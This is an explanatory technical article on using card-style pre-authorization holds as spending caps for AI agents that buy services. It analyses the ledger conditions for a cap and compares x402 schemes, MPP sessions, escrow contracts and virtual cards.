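# Pre-authorization holds as a spending cap for AI agents that pay for services

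## How a card hold reserves money and when it works as a cap

A pre-authorization hold is a sum that a card issuer sets aside on a customer's account for a purchase whose exact cost isn't yet known. Hotels, car rental companies and fuel stations use holds because they provide the room, car or fuel before they know the final price. While the hold is open, the customer cannot spend that money on anything else. The hold ends when the merchant charges the actual amount or the money is released.

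AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision, may also pay for things whose price often isn't known until the work is done, such as computing, data or the output of another model. A person who gives an agent the means to pay will usually want a spending cap, a total that the agent's charges must never exceed over a stated period or task. Holds can enforce such a cap only under four conditions, and the card industry's documents describe cases that break three of them.

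### A hotel bill and a tank of fuel

Most card payments involve five parties. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2010) describes a cardholder who pays a merchant, an issuer (the institution that gave the cardholder the card), and an acquirer (the merchant's bank). The fifth party is the network, such as Visa, which carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and calculates what each bank owes for the day. The industry calls this a four-party system, not counting the network.

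When a guest checks into a hotel for a stay that should cost about 100 dollars, the hotel sends a request for that amount to its acquirer, which passes it through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks, among other things, that the account has enough money and that nobody has reported the card stolen, then sends its answer back by the same route. If it approves the request, the hotel has an authorization. No money has moved, but the issuer now holds 100 dollars. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance gives the example of a customer with 200 dollars in a checking account. After a 100-dollar hotel hold, the account balance is still 200 dollars, but the available balance, the part that is free to spend, may show 100. On a credit card, the hold uses up credit instead of cash.

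A hotel can ask to increase a 100-dollar hold by 20 dollars when the guest orders room service. *Issuing authorizations*, documentation from Stripe, a payments company that lets businesses issue their own cards, uses this example. If the request is approved, the authorization grows to 120 dollars. If it is declined, the original 100 dollars stay on hold. Visa's *Best Practices for Authorization and Reversal Processing* (2016) explains that the increment adds to the earlier hold and does not replace it.

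Suppose the bill at check-out is 112 dollars. The hotel requests this final amount by sending a message called a capture, and the issuer charges 112 dollars and closes the hold. This charge is called the settlement, a word bankers also use for the transfer between banks that follows. The other 8 dollars return to the available balance, which is called a release. If the guest cancels, the hotel should release the whole sum by sending a reversal. If the hotel forgets, the hold expires after some days, depending on the network's rules and the issuer.

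A card hold needs two separate messages, one for the authorization and one for the final charge, and it reserves money in the time between them. PIN debit networks combine both into a single message, and the Federal Reserve noted in 2010 that they could not readily handle hotel stays or car rentals for that reason.

At a fuel pump, the final charge soon follows the authorization, but the station doesn't know the amount in advance. The pump first sends a 1 dollar request called a "status check". Visa (2024), in its rules for US stations, treats this as an authorization for up to 175 dollars and gives the station two hours to report the actual amount. Lenard (2022), presenting the fuel retailers' side in *Who's Responsible for Debit Card Holds?*, writes that the hold covers the largest possible fill-up, and that Visa and Mastercard raised it from 125 to 175 dollars in 2022 because fuel had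 become more expensive. According to Lenard, the pump also won't dispense fuel beyond the hold, which caps what the driver can spend.

Like the driver, an agent that buys model output doesn't know the final cost in advance. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and nobody knows how many tokens an answer will take until the model has produced it. A whole task may need one call or hundreds. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that when agents worked on the same coding problem several times, the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times between runs of one task. Specifying the task more carefully does not seem to help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared several ways of specifying coding tasks and found that the wording had no measurable effect on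 how much the cost varied between runs. The variation grew with the average cost.

For a single call, the caller can get the equivalent of the pump's shut-off by setting a maximum number of output tokens. At a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, a maximum of 50,000 limits the output charge to 50 cents. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, caps the output of each new response at the number of tokens left in the budget. But its runners don't store model prices, so the application has to track spending in dollars itself.

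### The ledger rule

Somebody has to record the holds and charges and decide whether the next request fits. For a card this ledger keeper is the issuer. For an agent it may be a wallet provider, a proxy server that sits between the agent and the sellers, or a contract on a blockchain. The arithmetic is the same for all of them. Let L be the limit, P the total of charges so far, and ΣH the total of all open holds. The available balance is

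A = L − P − ΣH

and the ledger keeper approves a new hold h only if h ≤ A. Here is a short run with a limit of 100 dollars.

| Line | Event | P | ΣH | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job X requests a hold of 40: approve | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | Job Y requests a hold of 50: approve | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | Job Z requests a hold of 20: refuse | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | Job X settles at 25, and 15 returns | 25 | 50 | 25 |
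| 5 | Job Z requests 20 again: approve | 25 | 70 | 5 |

The refusal in line 3 is justified even though the agent has not yet paid for anything, because jobs X and Y might each use their full hold, which would leave only 10 dollars. TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers*, the documentation of a ledger database, gives a similar example: with a limit of 100 and 70 already charged, a new hold of 50 fails immediately, rather than at the final charge. Stripe's spending controls likewise count both captures and authorizations.

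### Four conditions and a proof

With this rule, total charges never exceed L if four conditions hold:

1. The check and the hold are one indivisible step.
2. No settlement exceeds its hold.
3. Nobody can charge a hold after its release.
4. Every charge passes through a hold.

The proof tracks the sum P + ΣH, the total the agent would have paid if every open hold settled in full. The sum starts at zero. Approving a hold h raises it by h. The ledger keeper approves the hold only when h ≤ L − P − ΣH, and by condition 1 nothing can change between the check and the hold, so the new sum is at most L. Settling a hold h at a charge c adds c to P and removes h from ΣH. By condition 2, c is at most h, so the sum does not rise. A release removes h from ΣH, and by condition 3 no charge can follow from that hold. By condition 4, nothing else can raise P. So P + ΣH ≤ L after every event, and since ΣH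 is never negative, P ≤ L.

That last step assumes that nobody can enter a negative amount. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could enlarge its own allowance by handing another agent a negative share of its budget, a flaw that the next version fixed.

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, proves a similar result: total charges never exceed total reservations, which never exceed the starting budget. The proof requires that the estimate made before each call is never too low and that the provider never bills more output tokens than the caller's maximum. Together, these assumptions serve the same purpose as condition 2. A card issuer could in principle reject a capture that exceeds its hold, but a buyer of model output often cannot reject the bill, so the hold has to be big enough from the start.

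Drop any one of the conditions and the cap fails. Each example below starts from a limit of 100 dollars and an empty ledger.

When requests can overlap, a hold works as a cap only if the system checks the budget and reserves the money in one step. Otherwise, two requests for 80 dollars can arrive together, each pass a check against the same 100 dollars, and each get a hold, so the agent spends 160 dollars. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the amount with no other request in between. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, separates a preflight check, which rejects work that cannot fit the budget but reserves nothing, from a reservation, which records the maximum use before the work begins. The preflight check saves time, but on its own it does not cap spending when requests can overlap.

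**A hold works as a cap only if the seller cannot settle for more than the hold.** If an agent opens a 100-dollar hold and the seller charges 130, the charge must fail. TigerBeetle returns an error if anyone tries to post more than the hold, and Visa has the same rule for fuel pumps that clear in real time. For hotels, Visa's 2016 guidance asks for a further authorization only when the bill is more than 15 percent above the holds. The 1-dollar status check at fuel pumps may also let a charge exceed the hold. Stripe's default hold at a US pump is 100 dollars, so if the station relies on Visa's 175-dollar figure and the issuer has not answered with a lower one, a 140-dollar fill-up would settle 40 dollars above its hold.

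A hold works as a cap only if the seller cannot charge it after the money is released. Suppose a hold of 100 dollars expires and the agent spends the 100 dollars elsewhere. If the first seller then captures the old hold, the total charged is 200 dollars. This happens with cards. Stripe returns the money to the balance when an authorization expires, but its list of possible histories includes authorizations that merchants captured in full after they expired. Settlement closes a hold and releases whatever is left, so the condition also rules out capturing one hold twice.

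Some agent systems restrict when reserved money can be released. *AESP* keeps a reservation in place once a signed payment has left the signing component, because the agent could still broadcast it. If *Agent libOS* has sent work out and cannot determine the outcome, it charges the maximum unless a better measurement exists. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps two entries for money that is neither free nor spent. One is for reservations that provably never went out, which the system can return on its own. The other is for requests that may have had a real effect, which it can return only with outside evidence. On this account, a clean-up job that released everything pending would create new permission to spend. All three designs err toward leaving money unavailable, which is the right choice if enforcing the cap matters most.

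A hold caps an agent's total spending only if every charge goes through a hold. If a 100-dollar hold settles in full and a 20-dollar fee posts directly to the account, the total is 120 dollars. Stripe documents a similar gap. When its systems time out, the card network may approve a purchase in Stripe's place; Stripe then holds no funds, but the merchant may still capture them. Taxes, tips, exchange rates and later adjustments can also add charges outside the hold. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* excludes these from its guarantee unless the settlement rule explicitly covers them, so a dollar of budget in that paper means only permission to cause a dollar of charges under that rule.

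Card holds meet these conditions only loosely because they exist to protect the merchant. Visa describes authorizations as guaranteeing merchants that they can complete the transaction, and according to Lenard, a fuel station that sells without a hold might not get paid. If a hotel has already provided the room, honouring a capture that is late or slightly exceeds the hold is fair to the hotel, but it doesn't help a cardholder who was counting on the limit. An agent's owner who wants a hard cap needs a ledger keeper that either refuses such charges or sets aside enough money to cover them.

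Duplicate holds don't break the cap, but they waste or tie up part of the budget. Suppose the agent has a 100-dollar cap and sends one 45-dollar request twice, and the ledger keeper opens two holds. ΣH is now 90, so any further purchase over 10 dollars fails. If both holds settle, the agent has spent 90 dollars, which is still under the cap, but 45 of them bought nothing. If the duplicate never settles, 45 dollars remain unavailable until it is released. A milder form of this problem occurs at hotels. When a hotel codes an increment wrongly, the issuer may fail to match the hold with the final charge, and the guest sees what looks like a double charge.

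### A limit per purchase is not a cumulative cap

The proof depends on P being in the formula. Suppose a ledger subtracts only the open holds, so that A = L − ΣH. The total of open holds still never exceeds the limit. But an agent that settles each purchase before starting the next has the full 100 dollars available each time, so it can spend 1,000 dollars on ten purchases.

A limit per purchase has the same weakness. The 175-dollar limit at the pump applies to one fill-up, not to the driver's monthly fuel bill. That hardly matters for drivers, because a car's tank holds only so much and takes minutes to fill. But an agent with a limit of 5 dollars per purchase that buys something every two seconds makes 1,800 purchases in an hour and can spend 9,000 dollars without exceeding the limit.

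*AESP* applies both kinds of limit. The first of its eight checks compares the request with a maximum per transaction. The last compares it with running totals for the day, week and month, which include reservations that have not yet become charges. Including them matters most when a new period begins. A ledger can then reset the charges, P, to zero, but it has to carry over the open holds. If a ledger with a daily limit of 100 dollars clears both at midnight, an agent with a 100-dollar hold from 23:59 can spend another 100 dollars at 00:01. When the hold settles later that day, the new day's charges come to 200 dollars.

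## Agent payment systems that reserve money and those that only set a ceiling

The ledger rule works only if somebody sets money aside before the work starts, and only some agent payment systems do this. Some reserve the buyer's money by moving it into a separate account, from which the seller can draw later. Others only set a ceiling. They give the seller signed permission to charge up to a maximum but leave the money in the buyer's wallet, where other sellers can also charge it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the buyer approves a maximum and the seller charges the actual amount afterwards.

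### How an agent pays over x402

The most widely used of these systems is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025. It is named after one of the status codes that web servers send with every reply, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required" and had no agreed use for decades, but under x402 a server sends it with a price.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, give the example of an agent that wants weather data priced at 0.01 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar. The exchange runs as follows:

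1. The agent requests the data as it would request any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the amount, the currency, the recipient's address and the blockchain to use.
3. The agent signs a payment message with its wallet's private key and sends the request again with the message attached.
4. The server passes the message to a facilitator, a service that checks the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain.
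5. The server returns the data.

The sample reply in the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* sets a price of a tenth of a cent and a time limit of 60 seconds. The agent signs a transfer of a stated sum to a stated recipient, with an expiry time and a nonce, a number that makes the payment usable only once. According to Cloudflare, which supports x402 in its tools for agents, the facilitator never holds the buyer's funds.

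The facilitator first verifies a payment by checking that the signature is valid and that the wallet contains enough money. It then settles the payment by moving the money. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security study of x402, explains that the protocol separates these steps for speed, because a facilitator can verify a payment in milliseconds while the blockchain takes longer to confirm it. A server can therefore start work after verification and collect the money later.

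This resembles a card authorization followed by a capture, but without the hold. When a facilitator verifies an x402 payment, it reads the wallet's balance without changing it. Ling and colleagues don't even assume in their security model that the facilitator tracks the other requests it has just checked.

x402 had carried about 130 million transactions by May 2026, according to the same study. About 54 percent ran on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, and 35 percent on Solana. Three facilitators handled 71 percent of all the transactions. Monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since.

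Most of these payments don't need a hold because the price is fixed. x402 has three main payment schemes, and the simplest, "exact", transfers the advertised amount. Ling and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the 915 merchants in Coinbase's registry of x402 services offered only this scheme. Up to 2,835 listed services, including research and code generation, do work whose cost varies a lot with the request, yet almost all charge a flat price, with a median of 1 cent. Sellers can tolerate the variation in cost at that price, but a seller whose jobs cost between 10 cents and 5 dollars would either lose money on the expensive ones or overcharge for the cheap ones.

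### A signed ceiling under "upto"

x402 uses the "upto" scheme for a single request whose price isn't known in advance. In an example from Base's developer documentation, the buyer authorizes up to 10 cents and the work turns out to cost 4. Ihor's *x402 upto vs MPP Sessions*, a developer's comparison of two ways to charge for usage, describes the steps. The server's 402 reply states the maximum, here 10 cents, and the agent signs a permission for that amount. The facilitator checks the signature, the balance and the time limits, but no money moves yet. The server does the work, calculates the price and sends the actual amount, 4 cents, to the facilitator, which submits it to the blockchain. If the actual amount is zero, nothing goes to the blockchain and the permission expires.

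The "amount" field in the message format contains the maximum during verification and the actual charge during settlement. A ledger that records the field without the phase could show a 10-cent ceiling as a 10-cent charge.

Cantina's *Coinbase x402*, a security audit of the contracts behind these payments, shows that the contract rejects any charge above the signed maximum, but the signature doesn't fix the amount below it. In the version Cantina first examined, anyone who saw the signed message before settlement could submit it with a different amount, from almost nothing up to the full maximum, although the money would still go to the right recipient. Coinbase fixed this by adding the facilitator's address to what the buyer signs, so that only that facilitator can settle. Cantina accepted the fix but noted that it concentrates more power in the facilitator. A buyer who wants a hard cap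 should therefore count the whole 10 cents as spent until the real charge arrives.

Under the x402 specification, one signature allows one settlement. Settling uses up the nonce, so a seller that charges 4 cents against a 10-cent ceiling cannot use the same signature to collect the other 6.

The company thirdweb, which makes tools for blockchain developers, uses the name "upto" for a different scheme from the one in the x402 specification. According to *Server Side*, thirdweb's guide for sellers, the merchant can settle several times under the same signature until the charges reach the maximum or the signature expires. Verges, in *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, presents this as a convenience for chat sessions, since the user can sign once for 1 dollar and the seller can then charge 1 cent a hundred times. But it also means that after a 4-cent charge on a 10-cent signature, the merchant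 can still charge up to 6 more cents, and the guide shows how to keep a signature valid for 24 hours. Freeing those 6 cents in the buyer's ledger after the first charge is therefore correct under the x402 specification but not under thirdweb's scheme.

The verification step also may not confirm that a wallet can pay the maximum. thirdweb writes that the step ensures the payment is valid for the maximum, but the checks it lists compare the wallet's balance only with a minimum. In the guide's sample code the maximum is 10 cents and the minimum 1 cent, so a wallet containing 2 cents could pass the check and then fail to pay a 10-cent bill. Ling and colleagues ran their variable-pricing attacks against a thirdweb deployment, and their description of "upto" as a permission without a nonce for each charge fits thirdweb's design, not the x402 specification.

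### Thirty signatures on ten dollars

Suppose an agent's wallet contains 10 dollars. The agent asks thirty sellers for work at once and, under the x402 specification, signs a 1-dollar ceiling for each. Each seller's facilitator checks whether the wallet contains at least 1 dollar. It does, so all thirty checks pass and the sellers start working.

A card issuer would have subtracted the open holds, using A = L − P − ΣH. The blockchain records only completed payments, so the facilitators in effect use A = L − P, and the available balance stays at 10 dollars no matter how many ceilings the agent signs.

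| Bill from each seller | Total billed | Sellers paid | Sellers unpaid | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $9 | 30 | 0 | $9 |
| $0.50 | $15 | 20 | 10 | $10 |
| $1.00 | $30 | 10 | 20 | $10 |

The buyer pays at most 10 dollars in every row, but only because the wallet is then empty. If the owner adds 20 dollars while the signatures are still valid, the unpaid sellers in the last row can submit their payments again, and the total reaches 30. The buyer can be charged at most the total of all signed ceilings or the wallet's balance plus any money added before the signatures expire, whichever is smaller. Neither limit enforces a 5-dollar budget for this task.

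If the owner puts 5 dollars in a wallet and never refills it, the agent can spend at most 5 dollars, whichever scheme the sellers use. That cap comes from the prepaid balance, and the ceilings only add a limit for each seller.

The sellers are in a worse position than the buyer. A seller with a valid signature for 1 dollar can collect it only if the dollar is still in the wallet at settlement. The seller cannot see how many other ceilings the agent has signed, because the signatures stay off the blockchain until somebody submits them. The sellers who finish first get paid. The agent could also empty the wallet before settlement, as Ihor points out, although a single quick request normally leaves only a few seconds to do so. With a card, the issuer would approve ten 1-dollar holds and decline the other twenty, so those twenty sellers would know before doing any work that payment wasn't guaranteed.

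The buyer's own software can enforce a spending cap if the wallet counts every signed ceiling as a hold until it settles or expires. The wallet then won't sign a new ceiling that would take the total over the budget. *AESP* works roughly this way, since it reserves part of the budget before it signs. But the reservation exists only in the buyer's records. The owner can still move the money out by another route, so a seller has no reason to rely on it.

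A card hold limits the cardholder's spending and protects the merchant through one entry in the issuer's ledger. Without anyone in the issuer's role, a budget ledger on the buyer's side can still cap spending, but sellers bear the risk that the buyer's wallet doesn't hold enough to pay them. Protecting sellers requires reserving money so that the buyer can't spend it elsewhere.

### Deposits and vouchers

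The obvious remedy is to lock 1 dollar before each request in a contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. The problem is cost, because locking and then paying takes at least two blockchain transactions. Base's transaction fees are typically less than 1 cent, according to its announcement of a protocol that locks money for each purchase. That is negligible for a pair of shoes, but the typical x402 service itself costs only about 1 cent.

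x402's third scheme, "batch-settlement", spreads the cost by making one deposit for many requests to the same seller. The deposit opens a payment channel, an arrangement in which the buyer locks money once and then pays by sending signed messages directly to the seller. The messages are called vouchers, and each states a running total. The x402 Foundation's *Batch Settlement* lists six steps, here with a 50-cent deposit and a maximum of 10 cents per request.

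1. **Deposit.** The agent signs a deposit of 50 cents, and the facilitator submits it to an escrow contract.
2. **Voucher.** With its first request, the agent signs a voucher that lets the seller claim up to 10 cents in total.
3. **Verify.** The seller checks the voucher and serves the request without waiting for the blockchain. The work costs 4 cents, so that is what the seller records. For the second request the agent signs a voucher for 14 cents, the 4 it already owes plus another maximum of 10.
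4. **Claim.** From time to time the seller submits the latest vouchers from many channels in one transaction.
5. **Settle.** A separate transaction sends the claimed money to the seller's address.
6. **Refund.** When the channel is idle and the seller has claimed what it is owed, the rest goes back to the buyer.

Because every voucher states a total, the seller needs only the newest one. Submitting the 14-cent voucher twice doesn't produce 28 cents.

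The deposit also locks up more money than the seller can take. After the second request, the buyer cannot spend any of the 50 cents elsewhere, but the seller can take at most 14 cents because the buyer hasn't signed for more. With a card hold, the merchant could capture the full amount.

If the agent gives the thirty sellers deposits instead of ceilings, the x402 client software by default deposits five times the maximum for one request. A 1-dollar maximum then means a 5-dollar deposit, and the wallet is empty after two sellers. A developer can supply a function that limits each deposit to 1 dollar. The agent can then open channels with ten sellers, and the other twenty find out before they start that the wallet has no money left for them. Each of the ten can count on its dollar if it claims in time. Refilling the wallet doesn't increase what those ten sellers can collect, because they draw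 on their deposits and not on the wallet.

This assurance ties up the buyer's money. If every job costs 30 cents, an agent using thirty ceilings can buy thirty jobs for 9 dollars. With ten 1-dollar deposits, it can buy ten jobs for 3 dollars, and the other 7 dollars stay in channels until the refunds arrive. Deposits work much better when the agent keeps buying from one seller. A single channel holding 10 dollars has room for thirty 30-cent jobs in a row. Before the last job the agent owes 8.70 dollars, so the final voucher is for 9.70 dollars, still within the deposit.

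An escrowed deposit doesn't cap spending by itself, because the client software tops up a channel when it runs low. The x402 Foundation's sample code limits the size of each deposit but doesn't track the total, so ten top-ups of 1 dollar each pass the check just as one does. A per-purchase limit has the same weakness. To cap spending, a developer has to add a running total to that check or turn off automatic top-ups.

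A buyer can start a withdrawal without the seller's help, and the seller must claim its latest voucher before the withdrawal becomes final. In the sample configuration, a withdrawal takes 24 hours to become final and the seller claims every minute, which leaves plenty of time. A seller that keeps vouchers only in its server's memory can lose them in a restart, so the documentation advises storing them durably.

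Even here, payment doesn't depend on delivery. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for purchases that arrive late or need refunds, objects that none of x402's three schemes has a hold that lapses when the seller fails to deliver. The buyer's signature and the seller's own accounting determine what the seller gets. The objection is correct, since a seller could accept the 14-cent voucher, return an empty page and still claim the money. But a spending cap only has to limit what a dishonest seller can take, which the deposit and the latest voucher do. It doesn't have to ensure the quality of the purchase.

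### Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a company with its own payments blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. MPP also uses the 402 reply to request payment. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), an Internet-Draft still in progress, sets out a general format for such requests. MPP offers one-time charges and sessions, which are payment channels for frequent small purchases.

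MPP's *Sessions* describes an agent that uses a language model through a session with a 10-dollar deposit, at a price of 0.000025 dollars per token. The deposit is enough for 400,000 tokens. The session has these stages:

- The agent opens the session by depositing the 10 dollars in a reserve on the Tempo blockchain, and the server checks that the deposit exists.
- The server sends the answer in chunks. For each chunk the agent signs a voucher with a higher total, and the server checks the signature before it sends the next chunk.
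- The server can settle at any time by submitting its highest voucher. It collects what it has earned so far, and the session stays open.
- If the deposit runs low, the agent can top it up.
- When either side closes the session, the server collects the final total and the rest of the deposit returns to the agent.

Paying by the chunk reduces the buyer's risk. A 100-token chunk costs a quarter of a cent, so a seller that stops halfway through an answer gains very little from the chunk it didn't send. Under "upto" or "batch-settlement", by contrast, the agent signs for the maximum price of the whole request before it sees any output. Paying by the chunk suits text that arrives piece by piece better than a single indivisible result, such as a finished video.

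The owner cannot spend any of the deposit elsewhere while the session is open, regardless of the amount on the vouchers. MPP's documentation warns that sessions do not close by themselves, so the deposit stays reserved until the agent's software or somebody else closes the channel, or the channel expires. An agent that opens ten 1-dollar sessions and leaves them open ties up 10 dollars, even if it has bought only a few cents' worth of services.

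It also matters who keeps the ledger. According to the documentation, a server can name its own reserve contract, and a malicious server could name one that sends it the deposit. The client software therefore rejects any address except the standard one by default, and a developer can pin the exact contract the agent may use.

### Authorize and capture in a contract

Channels suit an agent that returns to the same seller. For a single larger purchase, such as an order that ships in two parcels, the system most like a card hold is the Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase built with the shopping platform Shopify. It copies authorize and capture step by step.

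The buyer signs the details of the payment, including the recipient, the maximum amount and the expiry times. A service called the operator then submits the authorization, and the contract moves the money from the buyer's wallet into escrow. According to Base, the operator can then capture the money in parts or void the payment, which returns whatever is left to the buyer. With a 100-dollar authorization, for example, the operator can capture 60 dollars when the first parcel ships and 30 when the second does, then void the payment to return the remaining 10. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the authorization expires. Sellers can also refund captured money up to a later deadline. For goods that need no delay, an operation called a charge authorizes and captures the payment in one step.

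The contract is stricter than a card network. Total captures cannot exceed the authorized amount, even by the 15 percent that Visa described for hotels, and no capture can occur after the expiry. The operator cannot change the recipient or raise the maximum, because the buyer's signature covers both. A seller that needs 120 dollars has to ask for another signature. Each purchase therefore meets the previous section's conditions that no charge may exceed its hold or follow its release.

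The designers chose an escrow contract over a lock inside the buyer's wallet because any wallet can send money to one, whereas a lock would work only with wallets that support it. The lock would have been more like a bank's hold, since the money would have stayed in the buyer's account.

x402 now has a specification for this kind of hold. A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, proposed a scheme called "authCapture" that uses the same escrow contract, and the x402 project accepted it in May 2026. It has a two-phase form, which locks the money first, and a single-step form, which pays the seller directly and allows refunds. The accepted change contained only the specification and no software, and in September *Agentic Settlement Protocol* still counted only "exact", "upto" and "batch-settlement" as shipped. Outside the standard schemes, Coinbase's *Authorization*, part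 of the documentation for its own checkout service, already describes an x402 payment that places a hold on the buyer's funds. Fortytwo offers a separate escrow contract for AI services that locks the worst-case cost, pays out the actual cost and lets the buyer reclaim everything after a timeout.

The discussion of A1igator's proposal raised a problem that issuers handle for card payments. An ordinary x402 purchase is over when the server replies, but a hold may last for days. A reviewer asked how the buyer's software would learn whether the seller had charged the deposit, and how it would request a refund. A1igator replied that this depends on the operator, and resisted making the facilitator the operator by default because buyers and sellers would then have to trust it much more. This affects the agent's budget. If a seller captures 3 dollars of a 10-dollar hold and voids the rest, the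 agent can use the other 7 dollars only after its ledger shows both events. The contract records them, so the agent's software can check there, but it must know which payment to look for and keep checking after the original request has ended.

### Budgets, virtual cards and payment tokens

Some systems limit spending on the buyer's side without changing the payment method. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, offers payment sessions with a budget and an expiry time. The service checks both before it signs a payment for the agent. This addresses the case of the owner who wanted to spend 5 dollars from a 10-dollar wallet, because the agent can use the signing key only through this check.

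How tight the cap is depends on what the service subtracts from the budget and when. If it counts each 1-dollar ceiling in full when it signs, it stops after five signatures. If it counted only settled payments, it could sign all thirty requests in the example before the first charge arrived. A budget in Amazon's records is not a deposit, so the sellers would still depend on the wallet's balance.

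A single-use virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for one purchase, usually with its own limit. An agent can use it at any shop that takes cards, even one that doesn't support x402 or MPP. Creating the card normally reserves nothing, so an owner with 10 dollars could create thirty cards with 1-dollar limits and have thirty ceilings on the same money, just as with the signatures. Unlike with the signatures, the issuer sees all thirty cards and places a hold for each authorization it approves, so it can decline the eleventh 1-dollar request. The holds are in place before the work begins if the sellers request authorization first and for a large enough amount. The card's limit is weaker at the final charge, because an issuer may have to accept a capture that it would have declined as an authorization.

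Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens follow the same order of events without giving the seller a card number. The agent passes the seller a token that stands for the buyer's saved payment method and works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The token only sets a ceiling. If the seller uses it to request a card authorization, the card's issuer checks whether the money is available and, if so, holds it. Until then, the buyer can issue tokens to other sellers against the same card, so an agent's owner who wants a total limit has to add up the outstanding tokens or set a limit on the card itself.

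| System | Money reserved before the work? | Ledger keeper | Maximum | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 "upto", x402 specification | No | None for open ceilings; the blockchain records only payments | Signed amount, one settlement | Deadline in the signature |
| x402 "upto", thirdweb | No | None for open ceilings; the unused part of each permission stays open | Signed amount, across several settlements | Deadline in the signature |
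| x402 "batch-settlement" | Yes, in an escrow contract | The contract for deposits and claims, the seller for the latest voucher | Deposit plus top-ups | No fixed date; the buyer can withdraw after a delay |
| MPP session | Yes, in a reserve on Tempo | The reserve for deposits and settlements, the seller for the latest voucher | Deposit plus top-ups | When the channel closes or expires |
| Commerce Payments Protocol and two-phase "authCapture" | Yes, in an escrow contract | The contract | Authorized amount | Set in the signature; the buyer can then reclaim |
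| AgentCore payment session | No money for the seller, only a budget check | AgentCore | Session budget | Set for the session |
| Single-use virtual card | Only once the issuer approves an authorization | The issuer | Card limit | Set for the card; each hold has its own |
| Shared Payment Token | Only once the card's issuer approves an authorization | Stripe for the token, the issuer for the hold | Amount set in the token | Set in the token; the hold has its own |

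## How much to reserve when the price is not yet known

Someone has to choose the size of a hold before the work starts. If the hold is 5 cents and the task turns out to cost 8, either the work stops partway or the seller asks for more than the buyer set aside. If the hold is 1 dollar, the task can finish, but the buyer can't use the other 92 cents until it does. Card merchants mostly start by holding a realistic estimate and raise it when necessary. A buyer of AI services can often calculate the largest possible bill and reserve that instead, which protects the cap better but may tie up several times the actual cost.

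### Estimates and increments on cards

When a merchant doesn't yet know the final amount of a purchase, it can request approval for an estimate, which Visa calls an estimated authorization. Visa once allowed only certain types of merchants to use one. Visa's *Expanded Eligibility for Estimates and Incremental Authorizations* (2019) added parking, electric vehicle charging and online grocery orders. By 2023, Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* allowed any merchant to use one, except for cash withdrawals or cryptocurrency.

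The merchant must give a genuine estimate, without adding an expected tip or a buffer for damage, and must tell the cardholder the amount and that further requests may follow. According to the 2019 notice, the estimate should be the expected or average price, and overestimating may lead to unintended declines.

If the estimate proves too low, the merchant can request an increment, as the hotel did for room service. A rental company might ask for another 200 dollars when a customer keeps a car for two extra days. Visa doesn't limit the number or size of these incremental authorizations, but it charges 0.02 percent of each one, here 4 cents, on top of its standard fees. The issuer can refuse the increment even though the customer already has the car.

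Fuel pumps shut off when a sale reaches the hold amount, and merchants cannot request an increase to the hold. Visa also prohibits increases for car washes and vending machines.

An owner who cares most about the cap should prefer the pump's rule, because a hold of average size is too small for the expensive tasks. If nine tasks in ten cost 5 cents and the tenth costs 55, the average is 10 cents, and a 10-cent hold falls 45 cents short on the tenth. Spending still stays within the cap if the seller stops and asks for an increment. But if the ledger keeper has to refuse, the 10 cents already spent may have bought nothing usable.

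### The most one call can cost

The bill for a single call to a language model has two parts, one for the text the caller sends and one for the text the model produces. The largest possible bill is

h = I × p + O × q

where I is an upper bound on the number of input tokens, O is the caller's limit on output tokens, and p and q are the prices per token. The caller chooses O. It has to count or estimate I, because each provider splits text into tokens in its own way.

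*Token Budgets* estimates I from the length of the input in bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a token is usually about four letters long, so the byte count is normally well above the token count. Suppose a model costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. The agent sends 8,000 bytes of English, or 2,000 tokens, and allows an answer of up to 2,000 tokens, but the answer takes only 500.

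| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold based on bytes | 1.6 cents | 2.0 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Hold based on an exact input count | 0.4 cents | 2.0 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Actual bill | 0.4 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.9 cents |

The byte-based hold is four times the bill, but it can still be too small because a provider may add its own text to the request, for example by expanding the descriptions of the agent's tools. The worst case for Anthropic's models in *Token Budgets* was an input 1.88 times the estimate, so the software doubles the estimate for that provider by default.

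A larger margin leaves more of the reserved money unused. On one workload, raising the margin from 1 to 3 cut the share of reserved money that the calls used from 60 to 30 percent. None of the 75 runs exceeded its budget at any setting, so the extra margin did not prevent any overspending there. With the complicated tool descriptions, however, a margin of 1 would have been too small.

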